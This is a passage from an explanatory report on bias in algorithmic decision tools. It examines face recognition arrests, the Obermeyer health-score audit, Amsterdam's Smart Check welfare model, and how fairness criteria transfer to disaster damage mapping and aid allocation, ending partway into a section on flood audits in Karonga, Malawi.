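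Human judgment can add to the racial disparity. Psychologists have long found that people are worse at telling apart faces of another race, which affects both the examiner who reviews the candidates and the witness at a line-up. The known cases may also overrepresent Black plaintiffs, because civil rights organisations brought several of the best-known lawsuits and may be more likely to hear about or take on such cases. The racial make-up of the dozen or so known cases is consistent with biased software, but it is not enough to establish how much of the disparity the software causes.

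### Why nobody knows the rate

Case reports are good evidence of how errors happen. A single well-documented case proves that a false match can get past an examiner, a detective, a witness and a magistrate, and shows which check each of them skipped. It cannot show how often this happens, because calculating a rate requires the number of wrongful arrests and the number of searches.

The number of known wrongful arrests is almost certainly lower than the true number. A suspect may never learn that police used face recognition, particularly if the warrant application mentions only a witness. Those who do find out need an alibi strong enough to convince a prosecutor, and usually a lawyer willing to sue. Some innocent people accept a plea bargain to get out of jail, and nobody knows how many of these cases involve a false match.

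The number of searches is uncertain too. Many American departments publish no figures, and HMICFRS found gaps in British records. Working out how often searches lead police to treat an innocent person as a suspect would require a complete log of searches and the outcome of each one. In Britain, 74% of 291,341 searches in one year, or about 216,000, returned a possible match. If one in 1,000 of those made an innocent person a suspect, over 200 people a year would be affected, compared with about two if the rate were one in 100,000. Existing records do not show which rate is closer to the truth.

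Live scanning produces better statistics because officers check most alerts within minutes and the camera counts the faces. In searches of stored images, the pictures are usually worse, the galleries far larger and the mistakes slower to be found. Figures from live scanning, such as the low false alert rate in Perth, therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from stored-image searches, which is the risk that Williams faced.

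### The police case for the benefits

Police forces and the British government argue that the benefits are large. An earlier version of the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* cites a study in South Wales in which searches of stored images cut the time to identify a suspect from about 14 days to minutes. The current version describes arrests and how a missing girl was found. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

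In the Australian trial, 100 deployments of live scanning led to 122 arrests. Officers also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, and checked on the welfare of 10 people. In Scotland, the official review found that face matching had made some contribution to investigations of online child sexual abuse and had helped to protect the wellbeing of the officers who do that work.

These are real benefits, and a ban would give them up. Their size is harder to judge, because police might have found many of the same people by other means, and a count of arrests after alerts does not show what the same officers would have achieved on ordinary patrol. A force could measure the cameras' effect by randomly choosing which of several suitable places get a camera on a given day, much as the Dane County experiment randomly chose the cases in which judges saw a risk score.

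Some of the benefit also depends on accepting more errors. British police forces complained that a more accurate search system gave them fewer suspects, and their complaint succeeded, Wilding and Boffey reported. An extra lead causes police little trouble if they check it properly before acting, but if they don't, the person in the photo suffers the consequences.

The government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for new safeguards and set up an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition. The watchdog will be able to calculate an error rate for stored-image searches only if forces record each search, the candidate they pursued and whether that person was the right one.

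## Audits in health care and welfare

Police records rarely show how a face recognition search turned out. Auditors in health care and welfare have sometimes had better data. In the United States, researchers obtained the inputs and scores of a tool that picks patients for extra care, along with the patients' later health records. In Amsterdam, journalists obtained the code of a welfare model, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its own records.

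### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, in which nurses coordinate the care of patients with complex illnesses and doctors set aside extra appointments for them. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used tool with data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

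Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score, so in effect Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was medical spending. The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration on cost would have found little wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, because they received less of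 it. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care, such as transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

Better prediction of cost would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic illness adds $5,000 a year to spending on a white patient and $4,000 to spending on a Black patient. The programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000, so white patients qualify with four illnesses and Black patients need five. Even if the score predicts cost perfectly, and is therefore calibrated for cost with equal error rates, the programme rejects Black patients with four illnesses while accepting white patients with four.

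### Changing the label

To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People often overstate that figure by quoting it as what a fair algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no forecaster knows in advance, and it only ever replaced white patients with Black ones. A more realistic test trained new models on different labels and compared the patients each one ranked in the top 3%.

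| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. But the selected patients then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

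The manufacturer repeated the audit on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined health and cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had done little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, while keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

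The repair was possible because the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results provided other measures of the outcome. Courts have no comparable record of crime to check arrests against. The hospital's records are also imperfect, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than the audit found.

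Later work has looked for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same choice of label, between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. With 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, AEquity could identify the least biased of the three. It can compare only recorded labels, so it would not have helped a health system that kept only bills.

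*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studied the choice of inputs in the same programme. The choice matters because an extra input can improve a forecast of the wrong outcome. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives two bus rides from the clinic and so costs less. A model without distance as an input gives them the same score. Adding distance makes the model predict cost more accurately but need less accurately.

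### How Amsterdam chose a criterion

Governments have used similar software to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and outsiders have seldom been able to test it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. Several of the best-known cases are Dutch. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that a national system for detecting welfare fraud was unlawful. In a separate scandal, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. That scandal also involved a risk-profiling algorithm.

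Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid a repeat. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published their findings about it in June 2025. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), their joint article, reports that the city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

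Caseworkers normally decide which welfare applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It used 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could see how each fact affected the score.

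Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes how the first version performed under several criteria.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

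The pattern resembles the one in Broward County. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct more often, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged.

The city chose to equalise the third row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden and that every group should bear the same amount of it. They rejected the second row because they thought it gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

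The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in the last row, but it is a percentage of all applicants in a group, not just those who did not need investigating, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet the city's criterion. Its false positive rate would then be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating.

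### Reweighting the past

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. This created a selective labels problem, because the files covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate. Over half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

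The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with experts checking the flags and no consequences for the applicants. By the city's criterion, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

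Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers as well. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the files contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. The applicants who didn't need investigating also total 50 in each group if the 60 Western ones count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. The weighted data then show no overall link between nationality and errors, so the model is less likely to penalise facts that are merely common among migrants.

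In tests on past data, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, since the city had not tried to correct for sex. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents. Lighthouse argues that improving one criterion will always worsen another. The theorems allow for gains in accuracy, but reweighting adds no new information about applicants.

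The city was satisfied and stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

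The model was trained on files in which most people needed investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess of flags. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

One possibility is that the mix of applicants changed. Suppose a model wrongly flags 25% of the sound applications in every group. If 60% of applications are sound in both groups, it wrongly flags 15% of all applications in each group. If, in a later batch, 80% of applications from Dutch people are sound and the figure for others is still 60%, the same model wrongly flags 20% of all applications from Dutch people and 15% of those from others. A test on old files cannot rule out such a change in applicants.

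The difference could also be due to chance. If 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The same 22% relative difference would be less likely to arise by chance if the error rates were higher.

The City of Amsterdam's project summary describes the model more favourably than Lighthouse does. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse based its findings on totals the city calculated for it, though the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

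Because of this, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the council backed him in April 2024. He said he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias. The team had wanted to test for about another year.

The decision returned screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice with biased results. In a letter to the council, apparently from 2024, the City of Amsterdam said it planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often mistakes occurred among people nobody suspected, which the training files could not show.

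### The people on benefits

The strongest opposition came before any of these results, from the city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council, which the city had consulted, advised stopping the project.

Its members objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They thought there was too little democratic control over the algorithm. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. This addressed the objection to the inputs, but no reweighting could resolve the objection that the use of personal data was disproportionate.

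Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the reporters that the council had distrusted the system from the start. She agreed that the existing process discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and official suspicion.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Testing more groups would help, but each would contain fewer people, and a pilot of 1,600 applications was already small for comparing women with men.

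Such distrust extends beyond Amsterdam. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated decisions about them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

### Flags that help and flags that burden

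Patients with high scores got help from a nurse, so the hospital's software harmed Black patients by selecting too few of them. In Amsterdam, applicants with high scores were referred to an investigator, so the first version of Smart Check harmed migrants by selecting too many of them. A criterion that suits one system can therefore miss the main harm in the other.

Suppose a care programme serves two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 who are seriously ill. It selects 60 ill and 20 healthy people from the first group, and 20 ill and 20 healthy people from the second. It passes Amsterdam's test because it wrongly selects 2% of each group, but it finds 60% of the ill people in the first group and 20% in the second. A test for equal detection rates would expose this gap, provided that the label measured illness and not cost.

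The contrast is not absolute. Places in a care programme are limited, so selecting a healthy patient can deprive an ill one of a place. A welfare investigation can spare someone a debt, because people who receive too much must pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the project's main aim, and the city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. A missed error could therefore hurt the applicant as well as the city, and the false positive share does not measure that harm.

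De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city would then offer money to the people it flagged, and the worst mistake would be to overlook someone. It would also need different data, since its investigation files cover only people who applied.

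## Arguments from the two cases to disaster management

Disaster agencies use software to outline buildings in satellite and drone photos, estimate which ones a storm has damaged, and predict where the next flood will do the most harm. A high score usually brings help, as it did in the hospital's care programme. Disaster specialists began to warn of bias in these tools in about 2019. They had few measurements of their own and argued from what had gone wrong in other fields, including criminal justice and face recognition.

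### What the specialists borrowed

Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning*, gave the two cases only a few sentences. They listed criminal justice and face recognition among the fields where people were already debating the ethics of machine learning, and noted that the city councils of Oakland and San Francisco had voted to ban face recognition. They thought it too early to know how that debate would turn out for disaster tools, so they recommended caution, a threat assessment for every new tool and detailed studies of specific cases. They did not mention COMPAS. For face recognition, they cited a paper about software that guesses gender, the same confusion that Grother and colleagues complained about.

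Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, made fuller use of both cases. Inness cited ProPublica's investigation as evidence that software built only for accuracy may treat people unequally, then asked how a model could learn prejudice from pixels alone. If most people in a city live in flats along paved roads and a few poor families live in huts with metal roofs, a model that misreads the huts loses little overall accuracy, so training does little to correct it. Inness noted that face recognition also works from pixels alone and had performed worse on some ethnic groups, and suggested learning from that field's response. For damage maps, Inness thought equal error rates across income levels might be a valuable aim.

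The huts example is a case of representation bias, so face recognition is a good precedent for it. ProPublica's findings are a weaker precedent, because much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates follows from unequal re-arrest rates.

In early 2020, the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), which the World Bank manages, helped to convene a working group on the subject. The group held seven online meetings, with an average attendance of 17, and the organisers also interviewed 14 data scientists. This work led to GFDRR's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021), which repeats the comparison with criminal justice and face recognition and urges disaster specialists to draw on the experience of other fields.

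The working group invented its examples, which GFDRR openly calls hypothetical. On "Null Island", experts train a damage model on photos of the capital because few good photos of other places exist. After an earthquake, the model undercounts damage in villages and informal settlements, and the capital gets too much of the aid. In "DisasterLand", planners use property values to decide which neighbourhoods to protect, so rich areas come first. These examples explain how harm could happen but are not evidence that it has. The same caution applies to the World Bank's *To harness machine learning for climate resilience, first address ethics challenges*, a blog post about the report. It describes an algorithm that finds 97% of large, wealthy houses but only 82% of homes in a poor neighbourhood, and gives no source for either figure.

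Gevaert, Carman and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management*, focused more on methods than on warnings. They wrote that criminal justice researchers had already studied fairness thoroughly, and invited them to work on disasters. They expected some audit methods to work unchanged but thought others would need adapting, because an aerial photo does not show which groups an auditor should compare.

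None of these publications measured how a disaster tool's errors differ between groups, but later writers use recidivism scores as a warning. *Auditing Flood Vulnerability Geo-Intelligence Workflow for Biases* (Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues, 2024) calls them a "quintessential" example of biased AI. In the DRJ trade article *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, the paramedic Emily James argues that criminal justice required audits only after COMPAS had done harm, and that emergency managers still have time to act before harm occurs. She also writes that risk scores turned out to reflect racially unequal policing "rather than actual recidivism risk". The Broward records do not support such a strong claim, because they cannot separate the effects of policing from those of defendants' behaviour.

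### Mapping damage and sharing out aid

Mapping damage resembles face recognition. When a drone photographs a house, the storm has already torn off its roof or it hasn't, so better images and training data can reduce missed damage and false alarms at the same time. A major danger is that some kinds of house are scarce in the training data.

Distributing aid has more in common with COMPAS than with face recognition, because floods damage a larger share of homes in some districts than in others and officials have to allocate the aid using imperfect scores. The same software can support both this task and one that resembles face recognition, so a developer may fix the problem known from face recognition but not the one known from COMPAS.

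Neither case applies completely to disaster management. COMPAS uses a person's past to predict that person's conduct, while a damage model estimates damage to a building. Arguments about what a defendant deserves therefore have no close counterpart, and the main question is who needs help. Some agencies assess damage by district, so a family whose house collapsed may get nothing if the district's average damage is low. GFDRR calls this aggregation bias.

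The groups to compare are also harder to identify. ProPublica had the sheriff's records of race, and NIST had either race or country of birth, but aerial photos come with neither. Gevaert and colleagues suggest using signs of poverty visible from above, such as small buildings, poor roofing materials, narrow streets and irregular street patterns. Local people would need to help choose the signs, because residents of different slums disagreed about which objects in drone photos were sensitive.

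An audit that uses a visible sign of poverty, such as a thatched roof, in place of income can misstate the gap between poor households and others. Suppose a model misses 30% of damaged homes with thatched roofs and 10% of other damaged homes. If 80% of poor households' damaged homes have thatched roofs, compared with 20% for other households, the model misses 26% of poor households' damaged homes and 14% of the others'. Comparing roof types gives a gap of 20 percentage points, but the gap between poor households and others is 12 points.

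In Broward County, the most criticized error was wrongly flagging people as likely to reoffend. After a disaster, the main concern is usually missed damage, because a family whose damaged home does not appear on the map may get no help. But which error is worse depends on how officials use the map. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes how, after Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana, people labelling drone photos made false-positive errors that led to the demolition of houses whose owners could have repaired them. No algorithm was involved, but one trained on such labels could repeat the mistake.

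### When help is scarce

A court can in principle release every defendant it considers safe, but an aid agency with 500 packages can help only 500 households, however badly the flood damaged other homes. The budget sets the threshold, so who gets help depends on how the software ranks homes, and a mistake in the ranking moves help from one household to another.

A project in Los Angeles shows how scarcity changes the choice of fairness criterion even when the score predicts recidivism. The City Attorney's office wanted to prepare plans for social services, instead of ordinary punishment, for people who kept returning on minor charges, but it had time to prepare only a limited number in advance. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built models to pick the 150 people most likely to have a new jail booking or case within six months. About 70–80% of those picked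 did return. Because a high score led to help, the researchers aimed for equal detection rates across groups.

The change of purpose also improved the label. New bookings are a poor measure of who commits crimes, but the office would use a plan only if the person came back, so a return was the event it needed to predict. Disaster agencies seldom have a label that fits its purpose this well. The cost of repairs, for example, is a weak indicator of whether a family can afford them.

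### New disasters and missing answers

Broward County assessed thousands of defendants a year, so ProPublica could check the scores against what happened next. Disasters are rarer and vary more. Inness notes that each one may involve a different landscape, a stronger hurricane or worse photos than those in the training data. A model that treats two groups equally after one storm can therefore treat them unequally after the next.

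*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes the use of damage-mapping software on drone photos and concludes that human oversight is the only practical safeguard in the near term. Police experience suggests that this safeguard may not be strong. An examiner, a detective and a magistrate all handled the false match that led to Robert Williams's arrest, and none of them stopped the arrest. Reviewers of damage maps will probably do better if they know the area and have evidence besides the photo the software analysed.

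Often nobody can say afterwards how many mistakes the software made. The accepted measure of a building's damage is an inspector's on-site assessment, but Manzini and colleagues explain that privacy rules and limits on sharing between agencies often keep these records from researchers. All 11 collections of aerial photos they found for training damage models relied on labels that came from the photos themselves. Such labels can be unreliable. When Manzini and colleagues compared labels from drone and satellite photos of the same 15,814 buildings, the labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings.

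Suppose the people who label photos of flooded houses overlook damage inside houses with intact roofs. A model trained on those labels learns to overlook it too, and a test against similar labels counts every missed house as a correct answer. The software could then pass a test for equal error rates while failing the people who live in such houses. This problem resembles the use of arrests as a proxy for crime, and testers of face recognition rarely have it.

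Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. GFDRR points out that an inaccurate model could stay in use for years before a large disaster reveals its errors. People harmed by those errors may not learn of them either. James notes that someone who is refused a loan gets a letter, while a patient who waits longer because software moved the ambulances gets no explanation.

### Two districts and 500 aid packages

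An example shows which parts of the dispute over COMPAS also arise when being flagged means receiving aid. A flood hits two districts with 1,000 homes each. It damages 400 homes in the river district and 100 in the hill district. The government has 500 aid packages, enough for one per damaged home.

Officials might start by giving both districts the same share, 250 packages each, which satisfies equal selection rates. At least 150 damaged homes in the river district would then go without, and at least 150 undamaged homes in the hill district would get a package. This would happen even if officials knew exactly which homes the flood had damaged.

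Now suppose they use software that finds 80% of the damaged homes in each district, and that 80% of the homes it flags in each district are in fact damaged.

| | River district | Hill district |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged homes | 400 | 100 |
| Damaged homes that get aid | 320 | 80 |
| Damaged homes that go without | 80 | 20 |
| Undamaged homes that get aid | 80 | 20 |
| Packages used | 400 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 13% (80 of 600) | 2% (20 of 900) |

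The software leaves 100 damaged homes without aid, compared with at least 150 under equal shares. Detection rates and the reliability of the flags are equal across the districts, but false positive rates differ, as the theorems require. An undamaged home in the river district is six times as likely to get a package as one in the hill district.

Here, a gap that large means that some households in the river district get aid they do not need, whereas it would be alarming if a flag meant jail. Suppose another program also finds 80% of the damaged homes in each district, but gives 40 unneeded packages to the river district and 60 to the hill district. Both false positive rates would be 6.7%. Flags would be right 89% of the time in the river district and 57% in the hill district, and the same number of damaged homes in each district would go without aid as before. Choosing between equal false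 positive rates and equally accurate flags, the choice that divided ProPublica and Northpointe, would therefore affect only who gets the unneeded packages.

Unneeded aid still does harm when supplies are limited, because each wasted package could have gone to a damaged home. This is a reason to reduce the total number of false positives, wherever they occur, but not necessarily to equalise their rates.

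Equal detection rates may not be enough either. The example treats all damaged homes alike, but poor households are less likely to have savings or insurance. Inness imagines a model that misses damage slightly more often in rich communities than in poor ones. Equalizing the error rates would mean improving the model's results for the rich, even though the poor were worse off to begin with. Someone who wants aid to reduce hardship could reasonably leave that gap alone, or even prefer it. Inness thinks policymakers and society should make this decision, not computer scientists alone.

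### Equal predictions after an unequal flood

The problem with equal shares also arises with real districts. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (Yesmin and Akter, 2025) adapts a fairness method from health care to rank 87 subdistricts of Bangladesh for aid after the 2022 floods. One part of the model predicts damage in dollars. Another predicts the district from the information the first part uses, and the model is trained to make this second prediction fail. One of the paper's main measures of fairness is the largest difference between districts in average predicted damage, which fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million.

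But the floods did not damage the districts equally. They submerged 94% of Sunamganj district, which suffered $159.6 million of the official $405.5 million in damage. A perfect model would predict more damage there than elsewhere, so a smaller difference between districts in predicted damage is not in itself an improvement. It could mean that the model no longer uses accurate information about where the water went.

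Yesmin and Akter's worry is reasonable. They argue that aid has tended to go to politically visible cities and that the official damage assessment may undercount remote areas. If it does, better measurements there would correct the label without forcing the predictions closer together. They also report that their model's errors in Sunamganj fell by 30%. However, they tested it on only 17 subdistricts, and their damage figures are inconsistent. The average they give for the 87 subdistricts implies a total of about $708 million, far above the official total they say their data match. The study is therefore more useful as an example of borrowing a criterion than as evidence that the method works.

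### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had warned about this kind of borrowing. Its "portability trap" is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Computer scientists learn to value reusable code. The same classifier can predict loan defaults or re-arrests once somebody changes the data, so it is tempting to reuse a definition of fairness too.

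Selbst and colleagues compare a program that screens job applications with one that scores defendants. If the hiring program wrongly accepts someone, the employer conducts an extra interview, but if it wrongly rejects someone, the applicant is no longer considered. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep a person locked up. The software may be nearly identical, but people have different reasons to care about its errors. Even two courts may have such different concerns that one should not simply adopt a system designed to be fair in the other.

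Retraining on local data solves only part of the problem. It can help a model recognize thatched roofs in Malawi, but it can't establish whether a village would rather help its oldest residents first or those with the most damage. Selbst and colleagues cite an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa. Its designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they paid for electricity.

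Gevaert and colleagues apply a similar argument to values. They retell a story about medical workers in Uganda who, during a famine, gave food first to women and children, whom they considered the most vulnerable. People then passed the food on to the elderly, following local customs of respect. The distribution would have looked successful in an audit that counted only deliveries. The workers could have objected that children needed the food more, but they first had to learn where it was going.

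Autonomy and privacy raise the same difficulty. International AI guidelines usually start from the individual's right to decide. Gevaert and colleagues cite research suggesting that many African communities give more weight to deciding together, and that many women in developing countries prefer to involve their partners when deciding whether to join a reproductive health study. An agency might therefore need to consult the whole community, not just individuals, before flying a drone over a village. What counts as private information also varies, so consulting one village does not show what another would accept. Group decisions also carry a risk, because a village's leaders may not speak for its poorest members.

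### The case for shared methods

If agencies took the warning against borrowing too far, each would have to start from nothing. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a chart for choosing a fairness criterion for a given setting. It acknowledges that the chart may be too prescriptive in some cases, but argues that ambiguity is no reason to stop writing guidelines. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) is less optimistic about ready-made solutions. Practitioners have found fairness software useful for learning about the subject but hard to adapt to their own systems.

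Methods for finding bias seem to transfer to other fields better than rules for removing it. Gevaert and colleagues show that a list of sources of bias written for machine learning as a whole also applies to disaster work. For instance, historical bias can arise when engineers train a flood model on records from before the climate changed. Masinde and colleagues audited a flood project in Malawi with model cards and datasheets, two standard forms for recording how a model performs and where its data came from. Neither form requires deciding in advance which fairness criterion is right.

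Some criteria can also be transferred, if auditors check the results locally. Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, applied the criterion of equal detection rates to maps of buildings in Tanzania and the Philippines. The biases differed between the two countries, so they recommend a new audit for each new place and use.

The law may make such audits more common. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act makes dealing with bias a legal requirement for high-risk systems, though researchers still need to develop measures suited to maps.

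James proposes three minimum standards for emergency management: checking the training data before using a system, reporting outcomes separately by area, income, race and language, and giving affected communities a formal way to object. These standards don't define a fair distribution of aid, so they avoid much of the portability trap. Reporting outcomes by group will be difficult where nobody has recorded who lives in the damaged homes. A community's right to object could help there, because residents can point out a street that is missing from the map even if no database records their income.

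## Audits of disaster tools

A household can lose priority for aid long before anyone decides who should get it. Its house may be missing from the map, or the map may record its walls incorrectly. A damage model may miss the house, and a programme that pays by mobile phone cannot reach people who have none. Researchers have measured errors at each of these stages, though mostly in one or two places at a time.

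### Buildings missing from the map

Many aid agencies have no local register of buildings, so they estimate damage from global datasets. *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, the study of Tanzania and the Philippines, tested four of these: Google Open Buildings, Microsoft's building footprints, the volunteer-drawn OpenStreetMap, and Overture Maps, which merges several sources. The researchers compared detection rates by local wealth, population density, urban or rural setting, and building size.

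*Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* found that all four datasets were less accurate than the researchers had expected. Detection was most unequal between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, detection in OpenStreetMap and Overture was also especially unequal by wealth and population density. The biases differed between datasets and between the two countries.

Google's data and OpenStreetMap struck the best balance between missing real buildings and showing ones that do not exist. Google gives each building a confidence score, and its result depends on the audit's choice to keep only buildings scoring above 0.7. An agency that mainly worries about leaving people out might prefer a lower cut-off.

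If a map omits more homes in one district than in another, aid planned from it can be unequal too. In an invented example, two districts have 1,000 homes each, but the map shows 900 in the richer one and 700 in the poorer one. A flood damages a fifth of the homes in both. An agency that applies this rate to the mapped homes will send 180 aid packages to the richer district and 140 to the poorer one, although each has 200 damaged homes.

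Comparing maps with each other costs less than checking them on the ground, but it gives weaker evidence. Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, compared Google's and Microsoft's building maps with OpenStreetMap in five cities. The maps matched well in Houston and Berlin, but there were signs of missing buildings in Accra and Caracas. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026) points out that OpenStreetMap covers rich countries much better than poor ones, so a building that Google correctly identified looks like a mistake if volunteers haven't mapped the area. Sekara, Martini and colleagues, in *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, compared maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft and found large disagreements, which show that at least one map is wrong but not which one.

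Models miss some buildings because the people who labelled the training data overlooked similar ones. Inness explains that training penalises a model for marking a building that the labellers overlooked. If labellers often overlook houses under trees, the model learns to ignore such houses everywhere.

These maps are already in use. *Beyond hype*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes how the group used Microsoft's footprints to study settlement patterns in Tanzania, one of the two countries in the audit.

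### Thatch and mud in Karonga

Karonga is a flood-prone district in northern Malawi. In 2020 the Malawi Red Cross and 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, collected photos there for an experimental system that ranks households by how badly a flood would hurt them. The system uses one model to classify roofs in drone images as thatch or iron, and another to classify walls in street photos. Masinde and colleagues audited both models.

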